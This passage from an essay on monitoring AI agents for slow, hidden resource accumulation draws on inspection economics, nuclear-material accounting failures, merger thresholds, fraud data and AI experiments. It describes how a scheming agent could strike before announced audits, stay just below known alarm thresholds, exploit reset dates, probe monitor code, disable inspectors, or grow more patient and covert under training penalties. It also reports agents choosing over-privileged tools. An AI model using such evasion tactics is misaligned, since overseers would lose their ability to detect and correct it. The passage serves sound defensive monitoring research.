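Overseers must also decide how much to reveal about where they look. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares a teacher who announces what an exam will cover with police who announce where they patrol. He finds that announcements work better when learning is hard or detection is expensive, because sparse, unannounced checks may not motivate anyone.

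Suppose overseers can check 10 of an agent's 100 accounts, and that taking something from an account is worth 1 to the agent. If the penalty for being caught is 20, hidden random checks deter theft from all 100 accounts, because the expected loss on each is 2. If the penalty is only 6, the expected loss falls to 0.6 and hidden checks no longer deter theft. Announcing which 10 accounts they will check would protect those 10. A better plan is to name 50 accounts and announce that 10 of them will be checked at random. Each then has a 20% chance of being checked, so the expected loss is 1.2, which is enough to deter theft from all 50.

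Concentrating effort in this way is a form of crackdown. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that random periods of unusually intense policing can be part of the best strategy for a police force that wants to minimise crime. An announced crackdown is less useful against a patient agent, because the agent can wait for it to end. Overseers would have to make crackdowns long or frequent enough that waiting sets the agent back.

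These inspection models leave out the greatest danger from an AI agent, which is that it could disable its inspector. The firm, the student and the driver can misbehave, but they cannot do that. An agent that can has a reason to act before an announced audit. In the invented case, if overseers announce an audit in period 10 that is certain to uncover the plan, the agent strikes just before it, with a 63% chance of success, and the value of the plan falls only from 0.58 to 0.52. Surprise audits that come every ten periods on average would reduce the value to 0.22. They would deter many more agents, but the rest would strike sooner, after 6 periods, with a 45% chance of success.

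Publishing an alarm threshold also helps the agent plan. If it knows that the alarm sounds above 8 units, it will gather exactly 8. It gains nothing by waiting longer, so it acts after 8 periods with a 55% chance of success, and the plan is worth 0.47 to it. If it knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and 16 units, with every value equally likely, and that crossing it means losing everything, it stops at about 6 units and the plan is worth 0.25.

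An enforcement threshold can stay secret from the people being monitored. In a suburb of Prague, officials sent speeding tickets only to drivers who were at least 14 km/h over the limit, and never announced this cutoff. Drivers did not bunch just below it. An AI agent might find a threshold more easily, by testing it across many small jobs or by reading the monitor's code.

Reset dates create a similar problem. If a yearly total resets on 1 January and the alarm sounds at 119 units, an agent can take 118 in the last week of December and another 118 in the first week of January. A window that moves forward every day, as in the Australian takeover rule, would catch this.

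### Selection for patience

So far, the agent's aims and patience have been fixed, and monitoring has changed only its incentives. If developers use a monitor's alarms in training, they also change the agent itself.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a model called Alex that learns from rewards given by human reviewers. When the reviewers discover that they rewarded bad behaviour, they change the reward to a large negative one. Cotra expects this to make Alex safe and honest in everyday situations, but training would still push Alex towards whatever earns reward, including misbehaviour that reviewers are unlikely to discover. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls this process a ratchet, in which each round of punishment produces a version that is more patient or harder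 to detect, until developers no longer see any misbehaviour.

Late corrections could also lead an agent to plan further ahead. If developers may revise a reward months later, training favours a model that accepts a low reward now for a higher final one. This is often desirable, because a model that expects a careful audit next month has less reason to fool today's reviewer. But the same habit would help it carry out a long series of unrewarded steps to gain control of its own rewards. Cotra accepts that short-term incentives may hinder such schemes and that much depends on the details of training. A model that learned to look further ahead might also come to care about people's lasting approval, a much less dangerous goal than power.

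Selecting against dishonest agents can reduce their number and still leave the developer worse off. Suppose training could produce any of 100 equally likely versions of a model. Sixty are honest, 30 seize resources hastily and succeed 10% of the time, and 10 are patient and succeed 58% of the time. The developer catches and penalizes 27 of the hasty versions and one of the patient ones. If every version caught becomes honest, the share of dishonest versions falls from 40% to 12%, and the chance of a successful seizure falls too. But if six of the 27 hasty versions become patient instead, that chance is slightly higher than before the penalties.

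The effect of selection also lasts longer than that of an incentive, which works only while the agent believes that somebody is watching. A disposition produced by training remains after the monitoring ends, even in an agent that has never heard of the monitor. Developers can avoid this selection by using alarms to revoke access and start investigations, and leaving them out of the training signal. But they can easily reintroduce it by discarding every version that sets off an alarm and retraining until one passes, which selects for versions that do not set off alarms.

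### Whether an early attempt is worse

Hastening is a weaker objection to monitoring than it may seem, because an early attempt is also more likely to fail. If r + h consists entirely of hazard, then of 100 agents that plan to make an attempt with or without monitoring, 30 lose their opportunity before they act when there is no monitoring, 58 succeed and 12 fail. With monitoring, 50 lose their opportunity, 25 succeed and 25 fail. There are 33 fewer successes and 13 more failures, so monitoring still helps unless a failed attempt does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a successful one.

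This count assumes that overseers would not have used the extra time to strengthen their defences. If they would have, an attempt in period 7 may meet weaker resistance than one in period 18. The count also treats each attempt as the last. *Can the AI afford to wait?* raises the question of how a defeated first attempt would affect later safety, since other and better attempts could follow. An agent under pressure might also try to negotiate or hide what it wants instead of attacking.

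One objection to deterrence is that failed attempts have some value as warnings. A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, asked whether making early AIs unwilling to rebel would remove these warnings, so that the first rebellion came from an AI too powerful to stop. The reply was that an AI could reveal evidence of its own or other AIs' bad intentions in exchange for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion. That would work only with AIs that want something the developer can offer and trust the developer to provide it.

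Overseers can also give an agent less reason to act by leaving it something to lose. Suppose an agent learns that an audit tomorrow will find its hoard, and that acting today has a 30% chance of success. If the audit would lead to a shutdown, the agent does better to act today. If overseers would only take back the hoard and narrow its access, and the agent values that future at 0.35 on a scale where shutdown is 0 and success is 1, it does better to accept the audit.

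A milder response weakens deterrence, however. In Avenhaus's game with a 5% false-alarm rate, if the loss from detection falls from 30 to 5 and the loss from a false accusation falls from 20 to 1, the chance of detection needed to deter theft rises from 27.5% to 67%. A result in *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) also favours severity. To keep an employee working hard indefinitely, the best monitoring produces rare bad news at random times, and the employer dismisses the worker as soon as it comes. But threatening dismissal is safer with a worker than with an agent that can strike first.

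Rewarding disclosure may ease this conflict. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspector who visits at regular intervals but suspends the visits while the agent reports its own failure to comply. Overseers could similarly let an agent declare surplus credentials with little penalty and respond severely only to hidden ones. An agent planning a seizure would probably declare nothing, but untidy agents would have good reason to declare their surpluses, which would leave fewer innocent ones to cause false alarms.

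All these calculations assume that the agent knows the risks and responds to them correctly. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) divide human offenders into sophisticated ones, who judge the risk of arrest accurately, and naive ones, who rely too much on other things, such as their own past experience. An AI agent could be naive in the same way. If overseers raise r + h to 0.10 but the agent still believes it is 0.02, the agent waits the full 18 periods. Of 100 such agents, 83 lose their opportunity before they act, 14 succeed and 3 fail.

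Among agents that will make an attempt anyway, secret monitoring therefore allows fewer successes than open monitoring, 14 in 100 compared with 25 in 100. Among agents with C between 0.25 and 0.58, open monitoring prevents every attempt, while secret monitoring still lets 14 in 100 succeed. With these figures, overseers should announce the monitoring if doing so would deter more than about 44% of the agents that would otherwise make an attempt. They could also hide the thresholds and audit dates while announcing that they keep running totals. Neither open nor secret monitoring would do much about an agent that overestimates its chances and makes its attempt in the first few periods, before any running total has had time to grow.

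## Evidence from nuclear plants, mergers and fraud

In the models so far, overseers who see a suspicious total act on it. Nuclear operators, competition authorities and employers have spent decades watching for slow losses and gains, and their records show how often overseers see a suspicious total and don't act. The records also show how companies and people behave when they know which amounts attract attention.

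### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in northwest England, dissolved used nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. It worked in campaigns, typically one for each customer's fuel. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) explains that the plant's accountants compared the fuel's expected contents, calculated from the reactor's records, with the contents measured by weighing and sampling the dissolved fuel in the plant's accountancy tanks.

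Around July 2004, a pipe feeding one of these tanks began to crack, and in January 2005 the leak became much worse. On 20 April 2005, staff found 83,000 litres of liquid on the floor of a sealed cell. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* says the liquid contained 160 kg of plutonium and 22 tonnes of uranium, though earlier accounts give 19 tonnes of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plant had lost track of enough for about twenty. The steel-lined cell held all of the liquid, and nobody was hurt.

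The accounts had shown a loss before anyone looked inside the cell. Differences of up to 0.45% in either direction were normal. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported the following differences, citing the operator's inquiry.

| Campaign | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 3 August 2004 | 0.59%, around August 2004 | 3.9%, on 13 April 2005 |
| 9 September 2004 to 29 January 2005 | 3%, on 17 March 2005 | An independent check confirmed it |
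| 31 January to 25 February 2005 | No significant loss, in March 2005 | 9%, on 14 April 2005 |

The first figure was only slightly outside the normal range, and the accountants were not worried. The 3% difference in March was more than six times the normal limit, but they attributed it to a mistake in a complicated calculation. The reassuring early figure for the third campaign seemed to confirm this, and the plant kept running. Senior operations staff did not learn of the accountants' growing concern until three campaigns in a row had shown high differences.

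Blaming the arithmetic was reasonable at first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a calculation error affects one campaign in 50 and a serious leak affects one in 1,000. A large discrepancy is then 20 times as likely to come from an error as from a leak. But if an independent check would repeat an error only one time in 20, a discrepancy that it confirms is equally likely to come from either. The confirmation should therefore have changed the response, because even odds of a serious leak would easily have justified a camera inspection. The inspection came a month later.

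The delay came more from the purpose of the accounts than from the statistics. Livens and Bodel explain that the plant kept the accounts to meet international commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons, not to detect leaks. The figures could take more than a month to produce after a campaign ended. The final balance for the first campaign arrived more than eight months after it ended, and would have taken longer if the accountants had not sped up the work.

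The plant also had instruments for detecting leaks directly. A gauge measured the depth of liquid in a sump, the low point of the cell floor where a leak would collect. According to Livens and Bodel, this gauge had spent 85% of its operating time since 2000 in a "low" alarm state. The operators had learned to ignore the alarm, and new alarms pushed old ones down the list on their screens. The gauge was also faulty. When investigators reset it after the leak, its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres.

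Samples from the sumps were even clearer evidence, because a clean sump should contain no uranium. A sample on 28 August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. The computer link between the laboratory and the plant was down, so the laboratory sent the result by fax, and nobody entered it into the system until the leak was discovered. Two later samples from a neighbouring sump also contained uranium, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone acted on them. Five other attempts to take samples during the leak brought up no liquid, and nobody repeated them.

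All the staff the inquiry interviewed had believed that a leak could not cause a loss on this scale and that the paperwork must be wrong. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes the same belief at every level of the organisation. THORP had been built to high standards, and people still thought of it as new after eleven years. Yet an earlier leak, discovered in 1998, had also gone unnoticed for years. The investigation that followed made 28 recommendations, mostly about the sumps and their gauges, but the company kept no formal record of which it had carried out.

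THORP is therefore some evidence that running totals work, since the accounts eventually prompted the search after the direct instruments had failed. It is weaker evidence that overseers will act on them. The accountants saw the problem but could not stop the plant, a decision that belonged to managers who were unaware of the problem. Even the camera inspection, which was supposed to take priority over production, was delayed several days because the managers responsible for it did not know why it was needed.

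### Missing plutonium at Tokai

At Tokai in Japan, the difficulty was that a large discrepancy had a plausible innocent explanation. News emerged in 1994 that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside a plant that made reactor fuel. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), by the anti-nuclear group WISE, reports that officials confirmed the material had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. A spokesman for the operator said the company had never expected so much to stick in the production line.

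Engineers call such material "holdup." It has not left the plant, but inspectors cannot weigh it in the usual way, and each new batch can leave a little more behind. A thief who removed the same amount in small steps would produce a very similar shortfall in the accounts. To rule out theft, somebody has to measure the dust in place or clean out the equipment.

The IAEA maintained that it had already known about the holdup, according to a North Korean statement that accused the agency of favouring Japan and that the IAEA (1994) later published. If the agency did know, it had detected the discrepancy and accepted an explanation for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* quotes a Dr Takagi, who thought that diversion was unlikely but warned that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not establish exactly where the plutonium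 was.

A larger shortfall appeared at Tokai's reprocessing plant in 2003. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the fuel was originally estimated to contain. The shortfall was about 3% of the total, or 8 kg a year. The government denied that anybody had removed plutonium illicitly (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003).

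Two months later the ministry revised its account, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). About 106 kg had gone into the liquid waste, 29 kg had been lost to radioactive decay, and 12 kg had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. That left 59 kg unexplained. The ministry said the IAEA had endorsed these findings.

The Tokai figures resemble the shared bias described earlier. If the original estimates ignored decay and understated the plutonium in the waste, the total would fall short by a similar amount every year even with perfect measurements. Investigators removed most of the discrepancy by improving the baseline. But an explanation found after 25 years deserves more scrutiny than one recorded in the accounts from the start, because people who need to explain a gap will look hardest for innocent causes. Even the remaining 59 kg was more than seven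 times the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb.

### The 300 kg cap on Iran's uranium

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium for fifteen years. Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, enriched to no more than 3.67%, or the same amount of uranium in other forms. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the cap was equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium. Iran had to sell any surplus abroad or dilute it to the level of natural uranium.

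The IAEA could check the total at short notice. Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant at Natanz, electronic seals protected stored material, and instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously. According to the agency's regular reports, the stock stayed below the cap from January 2016, when the limits took effect, until the middle of 2019. The reports also show that Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water twice in 2016, and corrected this by shipping some abroad.

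The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop observing the uranium cap and would take further steps every 60 days unless the remaining parties gave it economic relief. It said that it could reverse these steps. On 1 July 2019, the IAEA verified that the stock had passed the limit, by about 2 kg of uranium. A week later, it verified enrichment above 3.67%. Iran announced three more steps by January 2020, and the stock grew quickly:

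| Date | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|
| The cap | 203 kg |
| 1 July 2019 | 205 kg |
| February 2020 | 1,021 kg |
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg |
| June 2025 (estimate) | 9,875 kg |

Iran's accumulation was protracted but not concealed. The monitoring worked almost perfectly at first, catching an overrun of 1%, but neither the cap nor the inspections could stop Iran once it had decided to exceed the cap. Iran wanted the other parties to notice, since the steps were meant to put pressure on them, whereas an AI agent hiding a hoard would try to avoid notice.

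Later events also show the limits of measuring a stockpile by weight alone. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. The IAEA estimates that Iran held about 441 kg at that level in June 2025, which was less than a twentieth of its enriched uranium but much closer to weapons grade than the rest. The total weight would not have revealed this change, which was the most important one. Similarly, a count of an AI agent's credentials may not show that one of them gives access to payroll.

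Iran also reduced the monitoring. In February 2021 it stopped applying the agreement's extra inspection measures, and after that the IAEA could only estimate the total stock. After Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the enriched uranium. Such a cap depends on the party it restrains continuing to cooperate. An AI agent's overseers are in a stronger position if they control the accounts and servers that hold its resources, but a weaker one if the agent can move those resources elsewhere.

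### Mergers below the reporting threshold

American merger law provides a rare test of what happens when overseers stop looking at small transactions. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must tell the federal authorities about large mergers in advance and wait before completing them. In 2001, the minimum size for reporting jumped from $15 million to $50 million. The authorities were then no longer told in advance about many smaller mergers, though the rules on which mergers were legal did not change.

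*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines mergers of the kind that were reportable before the change and exempt after it. Because the number of mergers also rises and falls with the economy, the paper compares mergers between competitors with all other mergers in this group. General economic conditions should affect both, but the authorities are more likely to challenge mergers between competitors, which are more likely to reduce competition. If the numbers of the two types moved together before 2001 and diverged afterward, the loss of scrutiny would be the likely reason.

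A chart of Wollmann's data for 1994 to 2011, published by the American Economic Association, shows mergers between competitors rising sharply relative to other mergers after 2001. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to weaker scrutiny, which suggests that the old reporting rule had deterred many mergers without the authorities having to block them. The true rise may have been larger, because companies can choose not to publish the price of a deal.

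*Stealth Mergers* (2024) shows how much scrutiny drops at the reporting threshold. In 2020, companies reported 1,637 mergers, and the authorities investigated 169. They investigated about 8.4% of the reported deals that were within $50 million above the threshold. They did not investigate deals below it because nobody had notified them. A company whose deal is slightly above the threshold therefore has a reason to lower the price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary of a separate study, concludes that firms can and do structure deals to avoid scrutiny.

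Wollmann's comparison is strong evidence that companies respond to a reporting threshold, but the reform did more than raise the dollar figure. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, it also removed a reporting rule based on the percentage of shares acquired. The comparison counts mergers and does not show that any one buyer divided a large purchase into small ones. In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objected that more mergers between competitors do not necessarily harm customers, and Wollmann's first study did not measure prices or quality.

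*How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study by Wollmann, measured harm in the dialysis industry. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they rarely travel far, and a company can dominate a local market by buying a few clinics. Wollmann finds that exempt mergers of dialysis providers almost completely avoided enforcement, in sharp contrast to reportable ones. The exempt mergers made local markets more concentrated and worsened care, as measured by hospitalisation and death rates. A national dollar threshold ignores where the buyer spends the money, so it can exempt a purchase that matters a great deal in one town.

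The same purchases can also add up. If a chain had bought ten clinics from ten different owners in 2002 for $10 million each, it would have spent $100 million, twice the reporting threshold, without having to report anything. The threshold applied to each deal separately, as the alarm in the opening case did to each job. The threshold has since risen to about $134 million, and many deals have higher thresholds.

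In December 2023, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission addressed this gap in their new merger guidelines. Under the eighth guideline, when a merger is part of a series of acquisitions, the agencies may examine the whole series, including the company's past purchases and its plans, and judge the latest deal by the cumulative effect. The guideline resembles the Australian 3% rule but sets no numerical threshold, so a buyer cannot stop just below a known limit.

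The guideline has two weaknesses. It describes how the authorities intend to apply the law, but courts need not follow it. It also left the reporting threshold unchanged, so buyers still don't have to report small purchases. An authority can add up a series of these purchases only if it finds out about them, perhaps from a complaint or from the first deal large enough to report. By then, the buyer may already own most of the local clinics.

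### How long frauds last

Employees who steal from their employers most resemble the agent in the opening case. They have legitimate access, they often take small amounts repeatedly, and most try to hide the theft. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes the largest regular survey of such cases, the Report to the Nations. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and the median loss was $104,000.

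Frauds that lasted longer cost more. The final column of the table below divides each median loss by the midpoint of its range of months to give a rough estimate of the loss per month.

| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss | Rough loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 | $11,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 | $10,000 |
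| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 | $8,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 | $8,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 | $10,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 | $15,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 | – |

The last column falls for frauds of up to about two years and then rises again. It would fall steadily if the longest frauds had lasted because the thieves took less at a time. Rank may explain part of this pattern. Owners and executives took about $20,700 a month for a median of 23 months, while ordinary employees took $6,300 a month for a median of 8. People with authority over the accounts can apparently steal quickly for a long time. Taking small, plausible amounts may still help some thieves. False expense claims cost only $1,900 a month and typically lasted 18 months. But thefts of cash on hand cost almost as little, at $2,200 a month, and typically lasted only 9 months.

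Active monitoring is associated with faster detection. Frauds uncovered by surveillance had lasted a median of 6 months and those uncovered by automated transaction monitoring had lasted 7 months, compared with 24 months for frauds uncovered through the police. In organisations that analysed their data for signs of fraud, frauds caused a median loss of $70,000 and lasted a median of 9 months, compared with $150,000 and 16 months in organisations that did not. In organisations that used surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000 and the median duration was 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months in those that did not.

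These differences do not prove that monitoring caused the smaller losses. Organisations with a code of conduct had a 50% lower median loss, the same difference as for surprise audits, although a code of conduct cannot detect fraud. Losses were lower with all 18 controls in the survey, including employee support programmes. Well-run organisations probably have more controls of every kind, and may also lose less for other reasons. ACFE describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses.

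Better detection could lower the median detected loss without preventing any theft. Imagine two companies that each suffer ten frauds of $10,000 and ten of $150,000. The first detects all twenty, so its median is $80,000. The second detects only the large ones, so its median is $150,000. In a survey of detected frauds, the first company's monitoring would appear to have nearly halved the median loss.

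The survey also leaves out the cases most relevant to patience. Examiners could report only completed investigations, and each had to choose the largest case they had handled in the period. Undiscovered frauds are missing from the data, so the true typical duration could be much longer than 12 months. The survey cannot show how many thieves took small amounts for a while and then stopped.

### What carries over to AI agents

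The merger evidence applies most directly to AI agents. A fixed threshold for each transaction gives a company or an agent a reason to stay just below it, provided it knows the threshold and wants what it can acquire that way. The dialysis study adds that resources should be totaled in the place where they matter. For an agent, that could mean adding up its access to one payroll system across many jobs, even if its access to the company's systems as a whole looks modest.

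A company that monitors AI agents could easily repeat THORP's failures. It might send its security staff hundreds of alerts a day, most of them harmless, about agents that exceed their usual compute. The staff would learn to dismiss them, as THORP's operators dismissed a gauge that was almost always in alarm. The person who compiles the totals may also have no power to suspend an agent. One remedy is to decide in advance that any unexplained discrepancy above a certain size pauses the agent until somebody finds the missing resource. Staff who suspected a calculation error would then recalculate that day instead of letting the agent carry on.

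Some employers rotate jobs or require staff to take holidays, a simpler method that could also work for AI agents. These organisations had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the rest. This association is no stronger as proof than the others, but the mechanism is clear. Somebody else does the work for a while and may notice what is wrong. Overseers could regularly hand an agent's accounts and open jobs to a different model, which would have to explain every credential it found.

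The timescales in these human cases do not apply to AI agents. If the agent in the opening case did a year's jobs in a day, it could take its $2,000 by evening, so a monthly review that suits an employee might be far too infrequent. Overseers should set review periods by the number of jobs or the amount at stake rather than by the calendar.

In the ACFE survey, frauds with three or more perpetrators had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, over the same 12 months. But a human thief who recruits colleagues risks choosing one who reports the scheme, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey. An AI agent may not need to recruit copies of itself. Whether one copy would report another depends on what training has made it care about, so employers' experience with informers is a poor guide. Customers and suppliers, who provided almost a third of the tips,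 could still complain about an agent.

Human motives for fraud leave traces that an AI agent's motives would not. In 84% of the fraud cases in the survey, the perpetrator had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. An agent that saves up computing time would not show that sign, because it has no personal spending. Deterrence may also differ, because an agent has no career or personal freedom to lose. Of the fraudsters in the survey, 68% lost their jobs, and employers referred 54% of cases to the police.

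## Controlled experiments with AI agents

Experimenters can give an AI agent a known goal, control what it can take, and repeat the same situation with a different monitor, whereas fraud examiners who find a hoard have to infer what the thief was planning. Researchers have tested whether agents are patient, whether they take more than a task needs, and how they manage assets over long periods. They have also tested monitors that remember earlier conversations. Each experiment covers only part of the proposal, and none tests a monitor that totals an agent's own resources.

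### Whether agents learn to wait

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to study hidden behaviours that somebody plants in an AI model and that stay dormant until a trigger appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes attempts to produce a treacherous turn by training agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. A signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favoured an agent that turned. No agent learned to turn by itself, but the team could easily produce similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by training an agent to imitate examples.

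This is weak evidence against patience. The account is short and omits the number of runs, and the environments were simple. An agent that learns by trial and error may also rarely happen to behave well while observed, notice that the observer has gone, and only then misbehave. A language model has been trained on descriptions of such plans, so it would not need to discover one by accident. The planted behaviour shows that a network can retain a tendency to wait once training has instilled it.

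Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, measured how language models trade money now against money later. They asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. They asked each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent. In a further test of six models, varying the user's name among 36 names made little difference.

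Results from other measurements are less clear-cut. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire designed for people and found that they discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. On the questionnaire's scale, a typical person values a reward at half its amount when it is 77 days away, while the models do so when it is roughly 8 to 20 months away.

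By this measure, models are more patient than people but far less patient than Fish and colleagues found in *EconEvals*. A model with these rates would take $100 now unless offered about $160 to $260 in a year, while the models in *EconEvals* would wait a year for $104 to $112. The two teams did not test the same models, but a gap this large suggests that measured patience depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that most models' choices did not follow the pattern that standard theories of discounting predict.

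An agent that waits also has to respect deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money was needed in one to five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model that was the study's main focus, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 29 other models, the only ones that chose correctly at least 95% of the time were leading commercial models, including several from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

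The same team also changed Qwen3-4B's preference by adjusting its internal activity while it ran. One setting multiplied the odds of choosing the longer-term option by 3.4, though stronger settings damaged the model's writing. The evidence so far comes from one small model answering questions, but if the method also works on larger models and on plans they make themselves, developers might be able to make an agent less patient directly.

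None of these tests shows how long a model would wait to achieve a goal of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its answer on how people usually choose. Such an explanation may be wrong, but this one is plausible, because a model choosing for a user may simply be applying an ordinary bank interest rate.

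Even with a perfect measurement of an agent's discount rate, r, researchers could say little about how long it would wait. Suppose a developer replaces its models about once a year, so the hazard of waiting, h, is 1 per year. A discount rate of 4% to 11% would raise r + h only to between 1.04 and 1.11. The length of the wait would then depend almost entirely on how the agent responds to the threat of replacement and to improvements in its own prospects, and choices between sums of money cannot measure those responses.

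### Taking more than the job needs

There is better evidence that agents use more access than their work requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a test in which eleven models choose between tools with narrower and wider powers. The researchers first checked that the narrower tools could do each job, so no job required the wider ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports results apparently from the same test. Across 544 scenarios, six of eleven agents chose a tool with unnecessary powers more than 30% of the time.

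*FORTIS* (2026) finds the same habit under ordinary conditions, with no attacker trying to mislead the agent, and calls it a structural tendency of current frontier models. One cause is that a model may choose a more powerful tool when the narrower one lacks some optional feature. People are no more careful with access. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one vendor's study of company cloud systems found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Because unused access is so common, it is poor evidence that an agent is planning something.

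These experiments measure which tool an agent picks for a single task. An agent that always picks the most powerful tool may still keep no resources when the task ends. To show accumulation, an experiment has to track what the same agent keeps across tasks.

*SysAdmin* (2026) tests for power-seeking more directly, including the acquisition of resources, and uses a language model as the judge. Human reviewers checked 51 of the judge's positive findings and upheld 40, so about one in five was a false alarm. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 times with explicit instructions to acquire privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can evidently recognise blatant power-seeking, but an agent that keeps one spare credential per job would be much harder to classify.

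A positive finding also doesn't establish the agent's motive. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) warns that a test of a model's outputs cannot show that the model has a matching internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other settings. This limitation matters little for finding forgotten credentials, but a great deal for predicting whether the agent will ever use them.

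In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), language-model agents draw over many rounds from a shared pool that can run out. In representative runs of one version, the dominant agent consistently took slightly more than the others, and the pool lasted to the end. A per-round alarm would probably miss such a small surplus, and a running total would catch it. But the game gave that agent a superior position, so taking more did not necessarily break any rule.

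### Building assets through mediocre seasons

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated football league to test whether agents can carry out a plan lasting years, which is a separate question from whether they would. Each of 15 language models ran a club for 20 simulated years, with between 340 and 400 decision points. The model traded players, negotiated contracts and invested in facilities, and the club's board could fire it. In one version, the "Arena", all 15 models competed with one another and with a simple scripted manager.

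Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won the Arena with 76 points to the runner-up's 62. It won only four of the 20 league titles and spent the middle years in mid-table while accumulating assets it could later convert. Gemini 3 Flash, which led the table after five years, finished thirteenth after its board fired it twice. An observer who looked only at league positions would have underrated the eventual winner for years.

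Because this work was assigned, it is evidence of capability but not of motive. The scoring formula rewards growth in a club's net worth as well as titles, and the winner played accordingly. The Arena result also comes from a single run, and Wang and colleagues advise treating scores within a few points of each other as ties. Still, a patient agent would need the same skill of accepting unimpressive results now for a stronger position later.

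The experiment also tests the consistency that Carlsmith considers necessary for a long scheme. The model started a new conversation at every decision point and could carry its plans forward only in a notebook it wrote. Claude Fable 5 kept revising one plan for 20 years. Some other models rewrote their notes so completely that no plan remained, while one kept adding to its notes until the current situation was hard to find among the old entries. Claude Opus 4.8 twice wrote that it should invest its idle cash but still had about 2,100 million of it at the end.

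The notebook may let overseers read an agent's long plan, since an agent that starts each job with no memory has to store such a plan somewhere. Overseers could also delete the notes between jobs, though this would make honest work somewhat harder. An agent might disguise what it wrote, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many models have difficulty keeping even an undisguised plan usable.

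In the version with scripted opponents, the models that scored higher tended to cut slow-paying investments as the end approached. Claude Fable 5 went from 2.4 such investments per season to 0.8. At least some models can therefore adjust a long plan to a known end date, which matters for oversight because an agent with a scheduled retirement would have to do the same.

The models were much worse at discovering hidden thresholds. In the football market, a seller accepted an offer only above a price that the buyer could not see. The typical model made 30 offers for every completed signing, and the best made nine. This weakens the earlier suggestion that an agent could easily find a secret alarm limit by testing it. However, finding the seller's price was harder than finding a fixed alarm limit, because each rejected bid raised the price.

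### Monitors with memory

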